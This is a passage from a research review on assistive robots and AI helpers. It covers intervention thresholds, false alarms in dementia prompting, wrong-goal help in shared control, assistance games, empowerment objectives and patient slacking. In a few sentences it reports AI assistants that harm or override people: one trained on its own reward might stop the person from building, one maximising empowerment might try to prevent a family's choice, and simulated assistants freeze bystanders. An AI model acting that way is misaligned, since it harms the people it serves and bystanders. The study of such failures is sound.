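| MindClaw | 14.36% | 35.71% | 99.90% | 67.81% |

A robot that never stepped in would score 100% for silence, so a high silence score alone doesn't show good judgment. OneThinker stayed silent in every episode, including those in which someone needed help, and another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, stayed silent in 98.86% of episodes. Averaging the silence score with the rate of stepping in when help is needed doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that never stepped in would still get 50%. GPT-5.4 scored only five points higher than that, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below 50%.

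MindClaw keeps a table of where things are and where each person thinks they are, much as the robot Leonardo did. At each moment, a separate part of the program decides whether to update the table, reason about the person's state of mind, act or do nothing. When the researchers removed the table, the share of tasks completed fell from 14.36% to zero. This drop is better evidence that the table helps than MindClaw's lead over GPT-5.4, because the rest of the system stayed the same.

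Even MindClaw stepped in at the right moment in only 35.71% of the cases where someone needed help, according to the results table (the abstract gives 36.63%). It completed only about one task in seven, so it must also have often chosen or carried out the wrong action.

The results don't show why the other models stepped in so rarely. A model may fail to detect that someone can't find what they are looking for, or it may detect this but fall short of the confidence threshold it needs to reach before acting. Lowering that threshold would help only in the second case. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to know what probability the model assigns to something having gone wrong.

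### Noticing mistakes without raising false alarms

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models for this probability in *HelpMeOut*. They were interested in people with dementia or other cognitive problems, who may know what they want to do but make mistakes while doing it. Someone making instant coffee might forget to stir it, or pick up a fork to add the sugar.

A program generated 20,000 household tasks as written lists of actions, 12,000 of them with mistakes. The types and frequencies of the mistakes follow clinical studies. After each step, a model uses the name of the task and the actions so far to estimate the probability that the latest step is a mistake. A probability of 0.5 or more counts as an alarm. The model can confirm a forgotten step only when the person declares the task finished, because until then they could still go back and, for example, stir the coffee.

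The researchers compared large language models with people on 60 of these tasks, half of which contained mistakes. The first column of figures covers the 26 tasks in which a mistake was recognisable before the end.

| Who was monitoring | First alarm came at the mistake | False alarm in a correct task |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium reasoning effort) | 46% | 50% |
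| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 77% |

These models, which reasoned at length before each answer, raised many false alarms even though they were instructed to assume that a step was correct unless they had clear evidence against it. Several models without that reasoning behaved more like those in MindHelper and hardly ever raised an alarm. A model may therefore raise too few alarms in one test and too many in another, so its score on a single test doesn't show that it is cautious in general.

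The false alarms would be more of a problem in a real home, where most tasks probably go well. If 10 out of 100 tasks contained a mistake, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 5 of the mistakes on time and raise false alarms in about 27 of the other 90 tasks. The people in the study would catch about 7 on time and raise false alarms in about 15. These rates are rough because the comparison included only 30 correct tasks.

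A robot that knows the right way to do a task can still raise false alarms. In one test, a planning program that knew the goal looked for actions that made the remaining work longer. It raised false alarms in 62% of correct tasks because people often take a roundabout route without making a mistake.

An alarm threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if a false alarm does as much harm as a timely one prevents, which can't be true of every mistake in a kitchen. Warning someone about a stove they may have left on is worthwhile even at a low probability, while a warning about unstirred coffee can wait for better evidence. Wang and colleagues recommend that users and caregivers help set the thresholds.

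HelpMeOut gives the model a list of actions, so the model doesn't have to recognise them on camera as it would in a real kitchen. But the list leaves out useful clues such as hesitation and fumbling. The mistakes are artificial, although two clinical experts judged 10 of the 12 they reviewed to be plausible.

Neither HelpMeOut nor MindHelper tested the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable models. MindHelper tested GPT-5.5 only as a component of MindClaw, not in its direct comparison of models. The best current models may do better than these results suggest.

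### Prompting people with dementia

*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) tested a program that watches someone wash their hands and prompts them when they miss a step. The study shows how false alarms affect the people who hear them.

COACH uses a camera above the sink to follow the person's hands and the towel. It estimates which of five steps the person has completed: turning on the water, using soap, rinsing, turning off the water and drying. It also estimates how well the person responds to prompts. It then chooses whether to keep watching, give a simple spoken prompt, give a more specific one, add a video demonstration or call a caregiver. Its planning method, a partially observable Markov decision process, accounts for uncertainty in these estimates, so the program can wait for better evidence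 before it speaks.

Six residents of a Toronto care home took part, five with moderate dementia and one with severe. Each washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks. They did ten sessions without COACH, ten with it, ten more without it and a final ten with it.

With COACH, the five people with moderate dementia completed an average of 4.9 of the five steps without help from a human, compared with 4.4 without COACH. The caregiver had to step in about 60% less often. Two of the five account for more than 90% of that reduction. Two others rarely needed the caregiver even without COACH, and the fifth tended to skip the soap and ignored the machine's reminders, responding only when a human told her to use soap. The woman with severe dementia completed more steps herself but needed the caregiver as much as before.

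Some of the improvement may not have come from the prompts. The caregiver waited in the hallway during sessions with COACH unless the program called her or she felt she had to step in, whereas in the other sessions she stayed in the room and gave whatever reminders she thought necessary. People may have done more for themselves partly because she wasn't there to do it first. The group with moderate dementia completed about 46 more steps without human help over their sessions with COACH, but the researchers counted only 30 steps that any of the six people completed in response to its prompts.

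COACH missed 18 of the 165 mistakes people made (10.9%). It also prompted them in 26% of the cases where they were doing nothing wrong. Because people got most steps right, slightly more than half of its prompts (152 of 299) were unnecessary.

Most of the unnecessary prompts told people to use the soap, often when they had finished washing and were drying their hands. The program had correctly estimated that their hands were clean, but after several seconds its estimate drifted back towards "not washed" without any real new evidence. Waiting helps only if the program interprets new observations correctly.

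The unnecessary prompts irritated and confused some participants. One woman would ask what she had done and then tell the machine to shut up. People who were confused or frustrated were also less likely to finish the task when later prompts were correct. A threshold based only on the seconds lost to a false alarm would therefore be too low, because it leaves out the later help that people ignore.

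Missed mistakes caused less frustration but were more likely to stop the task. After a miss, the person usually couldn't finish alone, even if COACH recovered and gave the right prompt, and the caregiver often had to come in. This took some of the caregiver's time, but if the person lived alone, a miss could leave the task undone, so the same program might need a lower threshold for stepping in.

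### Waiting for the person to ask

A robot could avoid much of this guesswork by helping only when asked. *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution* (Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues, 2016) compared this approach with two in which the robot took the initiative as it and a person moved objects on a table. The robot helped either when it detected that the person needed help or whenever it could.

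People worked best with the robot that helped whenever it could, a result the team reported again in 2017. However, people preferred asking for help to having the robot step in only when it detected a need. The robot already had the task information, so holding back was less necessary than it would be for a robot that has to infer what someone wants in a kitchen.

A robot can also learn from people's requests for help when to take the initiative. In *Towards Proactive Robot Behaviour in Assistive Tasks* (Cucciniello, Andriella and Rossi, 2023), people played a memory game in which they could ask for assistance. The method learns from those games when people need help, and then learns how confidently the robot should take control. A designer can use this to fit the robot's decisions to a particular person instead of guessing b and c. It works less well for people who don't realise they need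 help, since someone who has forgotten the soap is unlikely to ask for a reminder.

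## When the robot finishes the wrong task

A wheelchair user wants the cup on the left of the table and pushes the joystick left, which alone would move the robot's hand at 1 centimetre a second. The robot has inferred that the user wants the bowl on the right, so it steers right at the same speed. Its blending weight, or share of the final movement, is 0.7. The user therefore contributes 0.3 centimetres a second to the left and the robot 0.7 to the right, and the hand moves right at 0.4 centimetres a second, away from the cup.

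If the user and the robot steer in opposite directions at equal speeds, giving the robot's command a blending weight of 0.5 would keep the hand still, and any higher weight would move it the robot's way. At 0.7, the user would have to steer more than 2.3 times as fast as the robot to move the hand any closer to the cup, which the joystick's top speed may not allow.

The robot may be taking the best route to the bowl, with its gripper at the right angle, when the user wants the cup. This is wrong-goal help, meaning help carried out well toward a goal the recipient does not have. The table shows what happens if the robot becomes faster while the user and the blending weight stay the same. The user alone would move the hand towards the cup at 1 centimetre a second.

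| Robot's speed | Hand's speed towards the cup if the robot infers the cup | If it infers the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm/s | 1.0 cm/s | −0.4 cm/s |
| 2 cm/s | 1.7 cm/s | −1.1 cm/s |
| 5 cm/s | 3.8 cm/s | −3.2 cm/s |

A more skilled robot speeds the user up more when it guesses right, but also slows them down more when it guesses wrong. A robot that steers at 2 centimetres a second adds 0.7 to the user's speed when it is right and subtracts 2.1 when it is wrong, so it must be right more than three quarters of the time to help on average. At 5 centimetres a second, it needs to be right only 60% of the time, but it would reach a bowl 16 centimetres away in 5 seconds instead of 40, which leaves the user much less time to react.

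### How a robot gets the goal wrong

A robot can arrive at the wrong goal in several ways, and they call for different remedies:

- It has too little evidence, as at the start of a reach towards two objects that stand together. Watching for longer usually helps.
- The goal is missing from its list. Fu and colleagues leave possible but odd goals, such as throwing the mustard, off their robot's list. Unless a robot notices that nothing on its list fits, a user who wants something odd gets help with something else, and watching for longer may only make the robot more certain of its mistake.
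- It treats a slip as a choice. A tremor jerks the joystick towards the bowl, and the robot follows. The opposite mistake is also possible. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) points out that a sudden change of command may be noise or a new goal, and that a robot which filters it out may take the user somewhere they no longer want to go.
- It treats a false belief as a wish. Someone pulls at a drawer because they think the scissors are in it. A robot that opens the drawer has read the movement correctly, but the person still has no scissors. Toddlers who fetched a toy caterpillar from its new box, while a man tugged at the old one, avoided this mistake.

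### Timid and aggressive help

The harm from a wrong guess depends on how much control the robot takes. *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) compared two styles of help. Eight students used their arm movements to steer a robot called HERB towards the farther of two objects. In the timid style, the robot's share of control grew with its confidence in its guess but stopped at a limit, so the user always kept some. In the aggressive style, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a minimum.

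The researchers also had the robot head for the correct object in half of the tasks. In the other half, it headed for whichever object was closest to the user's arm position, which at first was the wrong one. Tasks were easy or hard depending on where the target was.

Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. A wrong prediction by the robot added 30.1 seconds, which implies that tasks took roughly 13 seconds when the prediction was right and 43 when it was wrong. Timid help was significantly faster than aggressive help when the prediction was wrong. When it was right, the two styles took about the same time on easy tasks, but aggressive help was faster for every participant on hard ones.

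Across all the tasks, aggressive help was 19.4 seconds slower. But the robot was wrong half the time, so this doesn't show that aggressive help is worse in general. It might be faster with a robot that was nearly always right, especially for users who find every reach hard.

Participants mostly preferred the style that let them finish faster. Some said that after seeing the robot make a mistake, they no longer trusted the aggressive style and couldn't tell from the robot's movement whether it was right. A wrong guess can therefore make people resist useful help later.

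### Searching for scenes that go wrong

Dragan and Srinivasa chose the robot's mistakes in advance, but a laboratory study can easily miss mistakes that nobody thought of. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, gives the example of a robot that helps people steam vegetables. The robot works well with every participant in the laboratory, but in a home where the stove is far from the sink, it drops a pot of boiling water.

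*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) describes a computer search for scenes in which hindsight optimization, the shared-control method that weighs all the possible goals together, performs badly. Each simulated scene had two or three bottles on a table and a simulated user who steered towards one of them with some error. A scene scored higher the longer the robot took to reach the right bottle, up to a limit of 10 seconds.

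The program kept a grid of scenes, arranged by the distance between the bottles and by how far the user strayed from a straight line. Each cell held the worst scene found so far for that combination. Searching only for the single worst scene would be of little use, because it would probably find a user who always steers the wrong way. The program began with 100 random scenes and then repeatedly picked a stored one, changed it slightly and kept the result if it filled an empty cell or was worse than the scene already there.

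After 10,000 scenes with two bottles, this search had filled 63% of the grid, compared with 48% for random scenes. Predictably, the robot went to the wrong bottle when the user steered badly and the bottles were close together. But it also failed when the user steered almost perfectly and one bottle stood close behind the other. It stopped at the nearer bottle and stayed there while the user kept steering towards the farther one.

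In that case, the program's cost function dropped when the hand came near any object, so passing the first bottle made that bottle look like the goal, and more evidence wouldn't have fixed this. The simulated user also pushed more gently near each point on their path, and the robot's high-confidence command cancelled the push. A real user could get away from the bottle by pushing as hard as possible, but Fontaine and Nikolaidis note that the user would then have to "fight" the robot. Many of the people who need such an arm can't push hard.

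Removing the drop in cost fixed the two failures the researchers examined closely. But the drop was meant to help users line up the hand with an object, so they suggest making its range depend on how far apart the objects are.

The researchers reproduced some of the failures on a real robot with a joystick, so these failures were not just artifacts of the simulation. The search doesn't show how often such scenes occur in a home, though bottles often stand one behind another on a shelf.

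### Noticing that no known goal fits

When the user's goal is missing from the list, rescaling can hide how badly every listed goal fits. If the user's path has a likelihood of 0.001 for the cup and 0.00001 for the bowl, the cup still gets a probability of 99%.

The number β sets how strongly a detour counts against a goal. Designers usually fix it in advance, but one remedy is for the robot to estimate it for each goal from the user's behaviour. The estimate then measures how well that goal explains the behaviour. If the user reaches for the cup with only small detours, β for the cup is high. If the user is reaching for a light switch that isn't on the robot's list of goals, the movement seems to be a large detour from the path to any listed object, so β is low for all of them.

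In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues applied this to a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. In their example, someone pushes the arm away from their body while it carries a cup. The robot doesn't track its distance from people, and the push also brings the arm a little closer to the table, so the robot wrongly learns to stay close to the table.

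To catch this, their program compares the push with the gentlest one that would have changed the things it does track by the same amount:

β = k ÷ (2 × (effort of the actual push − least effort needed))

Here k is the number of directions in which a push can act on the arm, one for each joint. Suppose the arm has seven joints and the push took 9 units of effort. If 8 units would have lowered the arm just as much, β is 3.5, and the person probably meant to lower it. If 2 units would have been enough, β is 0.5, and they probably wanted something else. The lower β is, the less the robot learns from the push.

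Twelve people then corrected a real robot arm as it carried a cup. When they were correcting something the robot didn't track, this method brought its later movements significantly closer to what they wanted, but it made no detectable difference when the robot did track the relevant thing. Participants also reported less unintended learning with it, though the robot never identified what they had been trying to correct.

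In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) used β to set the robot's share of control. The share is 1 − 1/β, using the β for the most likely goal, or zero if that β is below 1. The robot therefore gets half the control when β is 2 and three quarters when β is 4. When they simulated a perfect reach to a goal that wasn't on the robot's list, the probability of one listed goal quickly rose to 1, but β stayed so low that the user would have kept full control.

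Eleven people used a keyboard to try the method on a simulated robot arm. When a task wasn't on the robot's list, they pressed significantly fewer keys and stayed closer to the intended path than with ordinary blending. They did about as well as with no help, which is the best result possible when the robot hands back control. In a pouring task, blending produced the smoothest movement, apparently because it forced people to a place where they couldn't pour, so smooth movement is poor evidence that the help is working.

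Low confidence is an imperfect signal. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that someone who steers very erratically towards a listed goal may appear to be doing something new, so the robot would withdraw its help from a user who badly needs it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes the opposite problem. A wish that isn't on the list may resemble one that is, so the robot treats the difference as a small error by the user. This becomes more likely as the list grows, because a longer list can explain almost any behaviour. The method also can't detect a false belief, since a person who reaches straight for the wrong drawer gives that drawer a high β.

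### Asking, undoing and giving the user the last word

Once the robot detects that it doesn't recognize a task, it can request demonstrations. The robot in Zurek and colleagues' study requested five for each new task and added what it learned to its list. Afterwards, people needed less effort than they did without help. But five demonstrations are a lot for someone who finds each one exhausting.

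Asking a simple question takes less effort, but the options the robot offers may come from the same faulty list. "Cup or bowl?" doesn't help someone who wants the light switch unless they can answer "neither". Asking also doesn't correct a false belief. Someone who wrongly thinks the scissors are in the drawer will truthfully say they want it open.

A robot can limit the damage by taking small steps that it can reverse, such as moving a few centimetres before it grasps anything, but it also needs evidence that it should reverse them. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation in which an assistant moved blocks out of a simulated person's way. Sometimes the assistant misjudged where the person was going and put a block on their goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited. The assistant could have moved the block, but it left it there because the person's waiting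 gave it no new evidence about the goal.

A robot's small movements may also hide a mistake, because the same few centimetres can lead towards two objects. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that correctly infers that the user wants a tissue but moves in a direction that would also suit a cup. The user can't tell that the robot has inferred the right object and keeps steering unnecessarily. If the robot had inferred the wrong object, the user would notice late. The paper proposes choosing movements that make progress and also show which object the robot has inferred, which may make the route slightly longer.

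Letting the user override the robot works for all four kinds of mistake, as long as the user notices the mistake and can act on it. One way is to cap the robot's share of control. If the cap is 0.4 and both steer at 1 centimetre a second, a user whom the robot opposes still moves towards the cup, but at only 0.2 centimetres a second, so a 10-centimetre reach takes 50 seconds instead of 10. If the robot steers twice as fast as the user, the cap has to be below one third. A low cap also reduces the help when the robot is right, and it lets the user's tremor override the robot as well as their intended movements.

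### Assistance games

Most of these remedies are added to a robot that infers a goal and then pursues it. In an assistance game, the robot never treats the goal as settled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this approach in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and Fern and colleagues' 2014 helper model has much the same structure.

In the game that Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) define in *AssistanceZero*, a person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward at every step, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the machine, and θ is the goal, which only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal, learns from what the person does, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.

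A robot that is rewarded for achieving a person's real goal, but is unsure what that goal is, has a reason to ask or wait whenever the answer could change what it should do. It gains nothing from merely seeming helpful, because its reward doesn't depend on the person's approval. If the person pushes left while the robot moves right, the push is evidence of what the person wants.

A robot can account for its uncertainty about a person's goal and still help with the wrong one. Laidlaw and colleagues count the original work on hindsight optimization, the method that got stuck at the wrong bottle, among earlier, small assistance games. The method kept a probability for every goal but updated those probabilities with a poor model of how people steer.

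Earlier assistance games usually had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400 in the block-building game *Minecraft*. The person sees a plan of a house, and the assistant sees only what the person does. Each correct block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

A standard learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to estimate which type of block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A separate planning program uses these estimates to choose the assistant's move. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179.

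Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. The assistant could also correct its own mistakes. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

The assistant depends on an accurate model of how people behave. Two models that pursued the goal as efficiently as they could finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The researchers did better with a model that combined planning with imitation of five people they had recorded. The game also avoids the problem of a missing goal, because any house is some arrangement of the available blocks, whereas nobody can list everything a person might want in a kitchen.

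The shared reward matters too. The researchers once tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so it could place the blocks itself.

### Help without guessing the goal

Assistance games still require the machine to learn what the person wants. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) cites arguments that human goals change and can't be identified. The machine could instead increase what the person can do, whatever their goal.

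Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens later. When chance plays no part, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. Du and colleagues describe a robot that controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place. Opening B and C raises the person's empowerment, but opening A and D as well adds nothing. The robot doesn't need to know where the person wants to go.

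Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference in their simulation with the blocks. The table shows the results when four blocks trapped the person in the centre of the grid. The averages leave out the failed attempts.

| How the assistant chose its moves | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
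| Inferred the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Raised the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference worked best when its list of possible goals was short and correct. Empowerment took more steps but worked without a list. When the person began in a corner, the methods differed less, and goal inference succeeded at least 90% of the time even with a bad list. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, because an assistant that had put a block on the goal could free the person by switching to empowerment.

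They also tested 20 people on *Lunar Lander*, the spacecraft game. A program that couldn't see the landing site adjusted each player's commands. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when its training rewarded empowerment as well as landing, and 17% when it rewarded landing alone. The extra reward led the program to slow and steady the craft, which made it easier to control. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the craft hovered and never landed, since landing ends the player's options.

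Calculating empowerment exactly is too slow for most realistic tasks. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to estimate how much the person's present action reveals about future states. They tested an assistant based on this estimate with a simulated partner in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. In a cramped kitchen, it scored 91. An assistant that inferred the partner's goal scored 39, which was worse than the 69 scored by an assistant that acted at random. The researchers didn't test their method with real people.

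Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, more empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for how well people do on average. One assumption is that people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Real goals aren't, and some reduce a person's options. For example, a family that has a child may have fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that only maximised empowerment might try to stop the family from having the child.

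*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that the assistant can also add options the person doesn't want. Suppose one control panel lets a person set a lamp to any of 16 colours, while another lets them fetch either the cup or the bowl. The lamp panel gives 4 bits of empowerment and the other gives 1, so an assistant that maximises empowerment would choose the lamp panel, even for someone who only ever wants the cup or the bowl.

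*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* instead measures a person's power by their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. By that measure, the panel that fetches the cup or the bowl is better. But somebody has to choose which goals count, and they could again leave one out.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to programs that help people write code. The assistant uses a language model to estimate how likely a continuation is, adds the longest one above a set threshold, and then stops. It is meant to write the routine parts and leave the important design decisions to the programmer. The assistant doesn't have to infer the programmer's overall goal, but it still has to predict what they would have written.

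### Harm to other people in the room

A robot that moves chairs out of a wheelchair user's way may leave them in someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in simulated rooms of 5 by 5 squares, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's actions had less influence on where they ended up than with an assistant that acted at random. They tested 100 room layouts for each set of abilities.

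| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered when it raised the user's empowerment | When it inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Assistants that empowered the user often harmed the bystander, and assistants that inferred the user's goal did so at least as often. The difference was significant only for the two more powerful assistants. Yang and colleagues think that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements got in the way of the user's goal. The empowering assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, because its calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

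In some layouts, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal. In others, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant left them there. That counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes free the bystander by accident. The percentages therefore include failures to help the bystander as well as active harm.

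Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to raise the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander. They tested it on 106 layouts in which the user-only version had disempowered the bystander. The new version increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The researchers weighted the two people equally but know of no objective way to choose the weights. The method also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a crowded room.

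## When the goal is right but the help is unwelcome

A helper can infer the right goal, achieve it, and still leave the person worse off. Suppose a man recovering from a stroke reaches for a cup as an exercise. A robot that hands him the cup has correctly inferred what he is reaching for, but he wanted to practise reaching. His hand takes the same path whether he is thirsty or exercising, so the robot can't tell which by watching that one movement for longer.

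People also have larger goals that a single action doesn't reveal. A child may want to learn how a puzzle works, and someone who asks for a particular cup may only want a drink.

### Children who ignore a request

In *When kids know better* (2013), Martin and Olson tested whether three-year-olds would put a person's larger goal ahead of a request. According to Nicholson's *Three-Year-Olds Know Better*, 58 children first examined objects that worked and objects that didn't, such as a real phone and a toy one, or a good marker and a dried-up one. In one task, an adult said she wanted to pour water and asked for a cup that the child knew was cracked. Children often gave her an intact cup instead.

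The children might have been following a simpler rule, such as never giving anyone a broken thing. To check, the researchers also had the adult ask for a faulty object for an unusual purpose that it suited. A cracked cup, for example, can still cut circles out of dough. The BPS Research Digest (2013) reports that the children then happily handed the object over, so they were considering what she meant to do with it. In another experiment, children warned an adult, without being asked, when she was about to use an object that didn't suit her goal.

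The woman with the cracked cup presumably didn't know about the crack and would have welcomed the swap. *What You Want Versus What's Good for You* (Martin, Lin and Olson, 2016) calls this a mild form of paternalism, which means overriding what people ask for because of what is good for them. It compares the swap to fetching a working lighter for a friend who wants to light a candle and has pointed to a broken one, which serves the friend's goal. Giving a toy to a child who asks for a working lighter is stronger paternalism, because the child wants to play with the flame and has no goal of avoiding burns.

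To see whether children would go that far, Martin and colleagues let 100 five-year-olds send a snack to another child. Participants saw this child on a screen and believed the child was in another room, but they were watching a recording. In most versions, the child on the screen asked for chocolate. A woman introduced as the child's mother then came in and said the child had been sick the week before. For some participants, she added that chocolate always made the child sick, and the child agreed. Each participant then chose one of two snacks to send.

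| Snack the child asked for | Other snack on offer | Did chocolate make the child sick? | Participants who sent the requested snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | Fruit snacks | Not mentioned | 15 of 20 |
| Chocolate | Fruit snacks | Yes | 5 of 20 |
| Chocolate | Carrots | Not mentioned | 17 of 20 |
| Chocolate | Carrots | Yes | 15 of 20 |
| Carrots | Chocolate | Not mentioned | 15 of 20 |

The warning changed most participants' choice when the alternative was fruit snacks. Nearly all of them could repeat the request afterwards, so they hadn't forgotten it. When the alternative was carrots, most sent the chocolate anyway. The last row shows that they weren't just sending the snack they liked best. Martin and colleagues conclude that five-year-olds weigh the harm against what the person wants. Fruit snacks avoid the sickness and are still a treat, but carrots would probably disappoint someone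 who wanted chocolate.

The participants had to send something, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have refused the request outright. They may also have wanted to avoid blame if the child fell ill. Only 4 of the 15 who overrode the request said they did so because the child might get sick.

It is also unclear whether participants were overruling anyone. The child on the screen asked for chocolate before the mother's reminder, and nobody asked again afterwards. A participant could reasonably have guessed that the child would now settle for fruit snacks.

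One test of whether an override serves the recipient is whether they would agree to it if they knew what the helper knows. The woman would probably accept the intact cup. A man who knows that chocolate makes him ill and still wants some would not accept the carrots, so a helper who brings them is replacing his judgment with the helper's. *Children's Normative Evaluations of Pro- and Anti-Autonomy Decisions* reports that children consider a person's welfare when judging whether to override that person's choice, much as adults do.

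A robot can often check whether the person would agree instead of guessing. If someone asks for the cracked cup, the robot can mention the crack and let them choose, as the three-year-olds did when they gave a warning. Swapping the cups silently saves a few seconds, but the robot may not know whether the person wants the cracked one for cutting dough.

### When an adult takes over

Someone who is stuck may prefer to solve the problem alone. In *Does he need help or can he help himself?* (Kim, Sodian and Paulus, 2014), 51 children finished stories in which one character failed at something, for example because an object was out of reach, while another watched. Children aged three and a half mostly expected the onlooker to help. Those aged four and a half and five and a half were just as likely to expect the first character to manage alone. These answers show what the children thought would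 happen, which may differ from what they thought the character would prefer.

Leonard and colleagues (2021) found that children also gave up sooner on a new task after an adult had taken over an earlier one.

The important comparison is between children whose earlier task an adult took over and children who got other help on it. If the researchers had compared the first group only with children left alone, any contact with a helpful adult might have explained the result. For instance, children might have stopped trying because they expected the adult to step in again. Other help also creates some of that expectation, but it leaves the child to solve the task.

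Using a new task also matters, because a child who has just watched an adult solve a puzzle may lose interest in that puzzle once there is nothing left to work out. Giving up sooner on a different task suggests that the child has become less willing to try, though it doesn't show whether the change lasts or why it happens. When adults take over, children lose the chance to succeed, and they may also conclude that the adult thinks they can't.

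### Patients who let the robot do the work

Rehabilitation robots guide a patient's arm or leg through exercises after a stroke or spinal injury, to help the patient recover some movement. The robot can easily infer the immediate goal, because the exercise sets it. The larger goal is for the patient to manage without the robot, and therapists think the patient's own effort is essential for that.

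Patients sometimes put in less effort when a robot can do the work. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) describes people with partial spinal cord injuries who used 60% less energy when a robot moved their legs along a fairly rigid path than when therapists helped them walk by hand. In another study, people who had had strokes let a robot take over much of the work of lifting their arm.

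Researchers call this slacking, although the patients may not be aware of it. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (Reinkensmeyer, 2026) defines it as a slow, automatic reduction in effort when movement errors are small. A robot that keeps errors small therefore removes the signal that would make the patient work harder.

Secoli, Milot and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, measured this in 13 people whose left arm was weak after a stroke. Participants moved the arm from side to side to follow a dot on a screen, while a robotic frame around the arm gave as much support as it needed to stay on target. The researchers also measured the arm's weight by having each person relax it completely and recording the force the robot used to lift it.

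On the basic task, participants held up about half the weight of their arm and the robot held up the rest. When they also had to watch for symbols in the corners of the screen and click a mouse when certain ones appeared, they held up only about a quarter of the arm's weight, and their vertical errors doubled. When the robot beeped faster as the errors grew, their effort returned nearly to its earlier level, and they did about as well with the symbols as they had without the beeps.

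The beeps also increased effort when there were no symbols to watch for. The participants must therefore have been able to do more than half the lifting, so weakness alone can't explain why the robot had been doing so much. Healthy young people slacked significantly less when distracted, but they needed almost no support to begin with. The five stroke survivors who used their unaffected arm were too few for a clear comparison.

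It is harder to show that slacking slows recovery. Reinkensmeyer knows of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early version of Lokomat, a robot for practising walking, that had no way to prevent slacking. In the other, a robot moved people's wrists while they stayed passive. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites an analysis in which patients who slacked more also improved less. But people with more severe injuries might rely more on the robot and also recover less, however hard they tried.

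Robotic assistance isn't harmful in itself. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer cite a trial in which people who practised a lot with a hand robot gained more than people who practised with it less and also did unassisted exercises. Another trial compared a robot that assisted arm movements with one that resisted them and found no significant difference. Help can also give people a reason to practise, since, as one patient asked, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?"

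### Help that fades

Engineers responded with controllers that give the patient just enough help to complete the movement. Some don't correct small errors, because even healthy people never repeat a movement exactly. Others let the patient try alone first, then help after a fixed time or once the patient pushes hard enough. If the robot waits for a push, though, a patient may push just enough to start it and then let it do the rest.

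Many controllers also reduce their help from one movement to the next. A simple rule for this is:

next help = f × current help + g × error

The error is how far the last movement was from the desired one, and g sets how strongly the robot responds to it. The forgetting factor f is the share of the current help that the robot keeps. If f is 1 and the patient makes no errors, the help never changes. If f is below 1, the help shrinks after every accurate movement and grows again if the patient starts to struggle.

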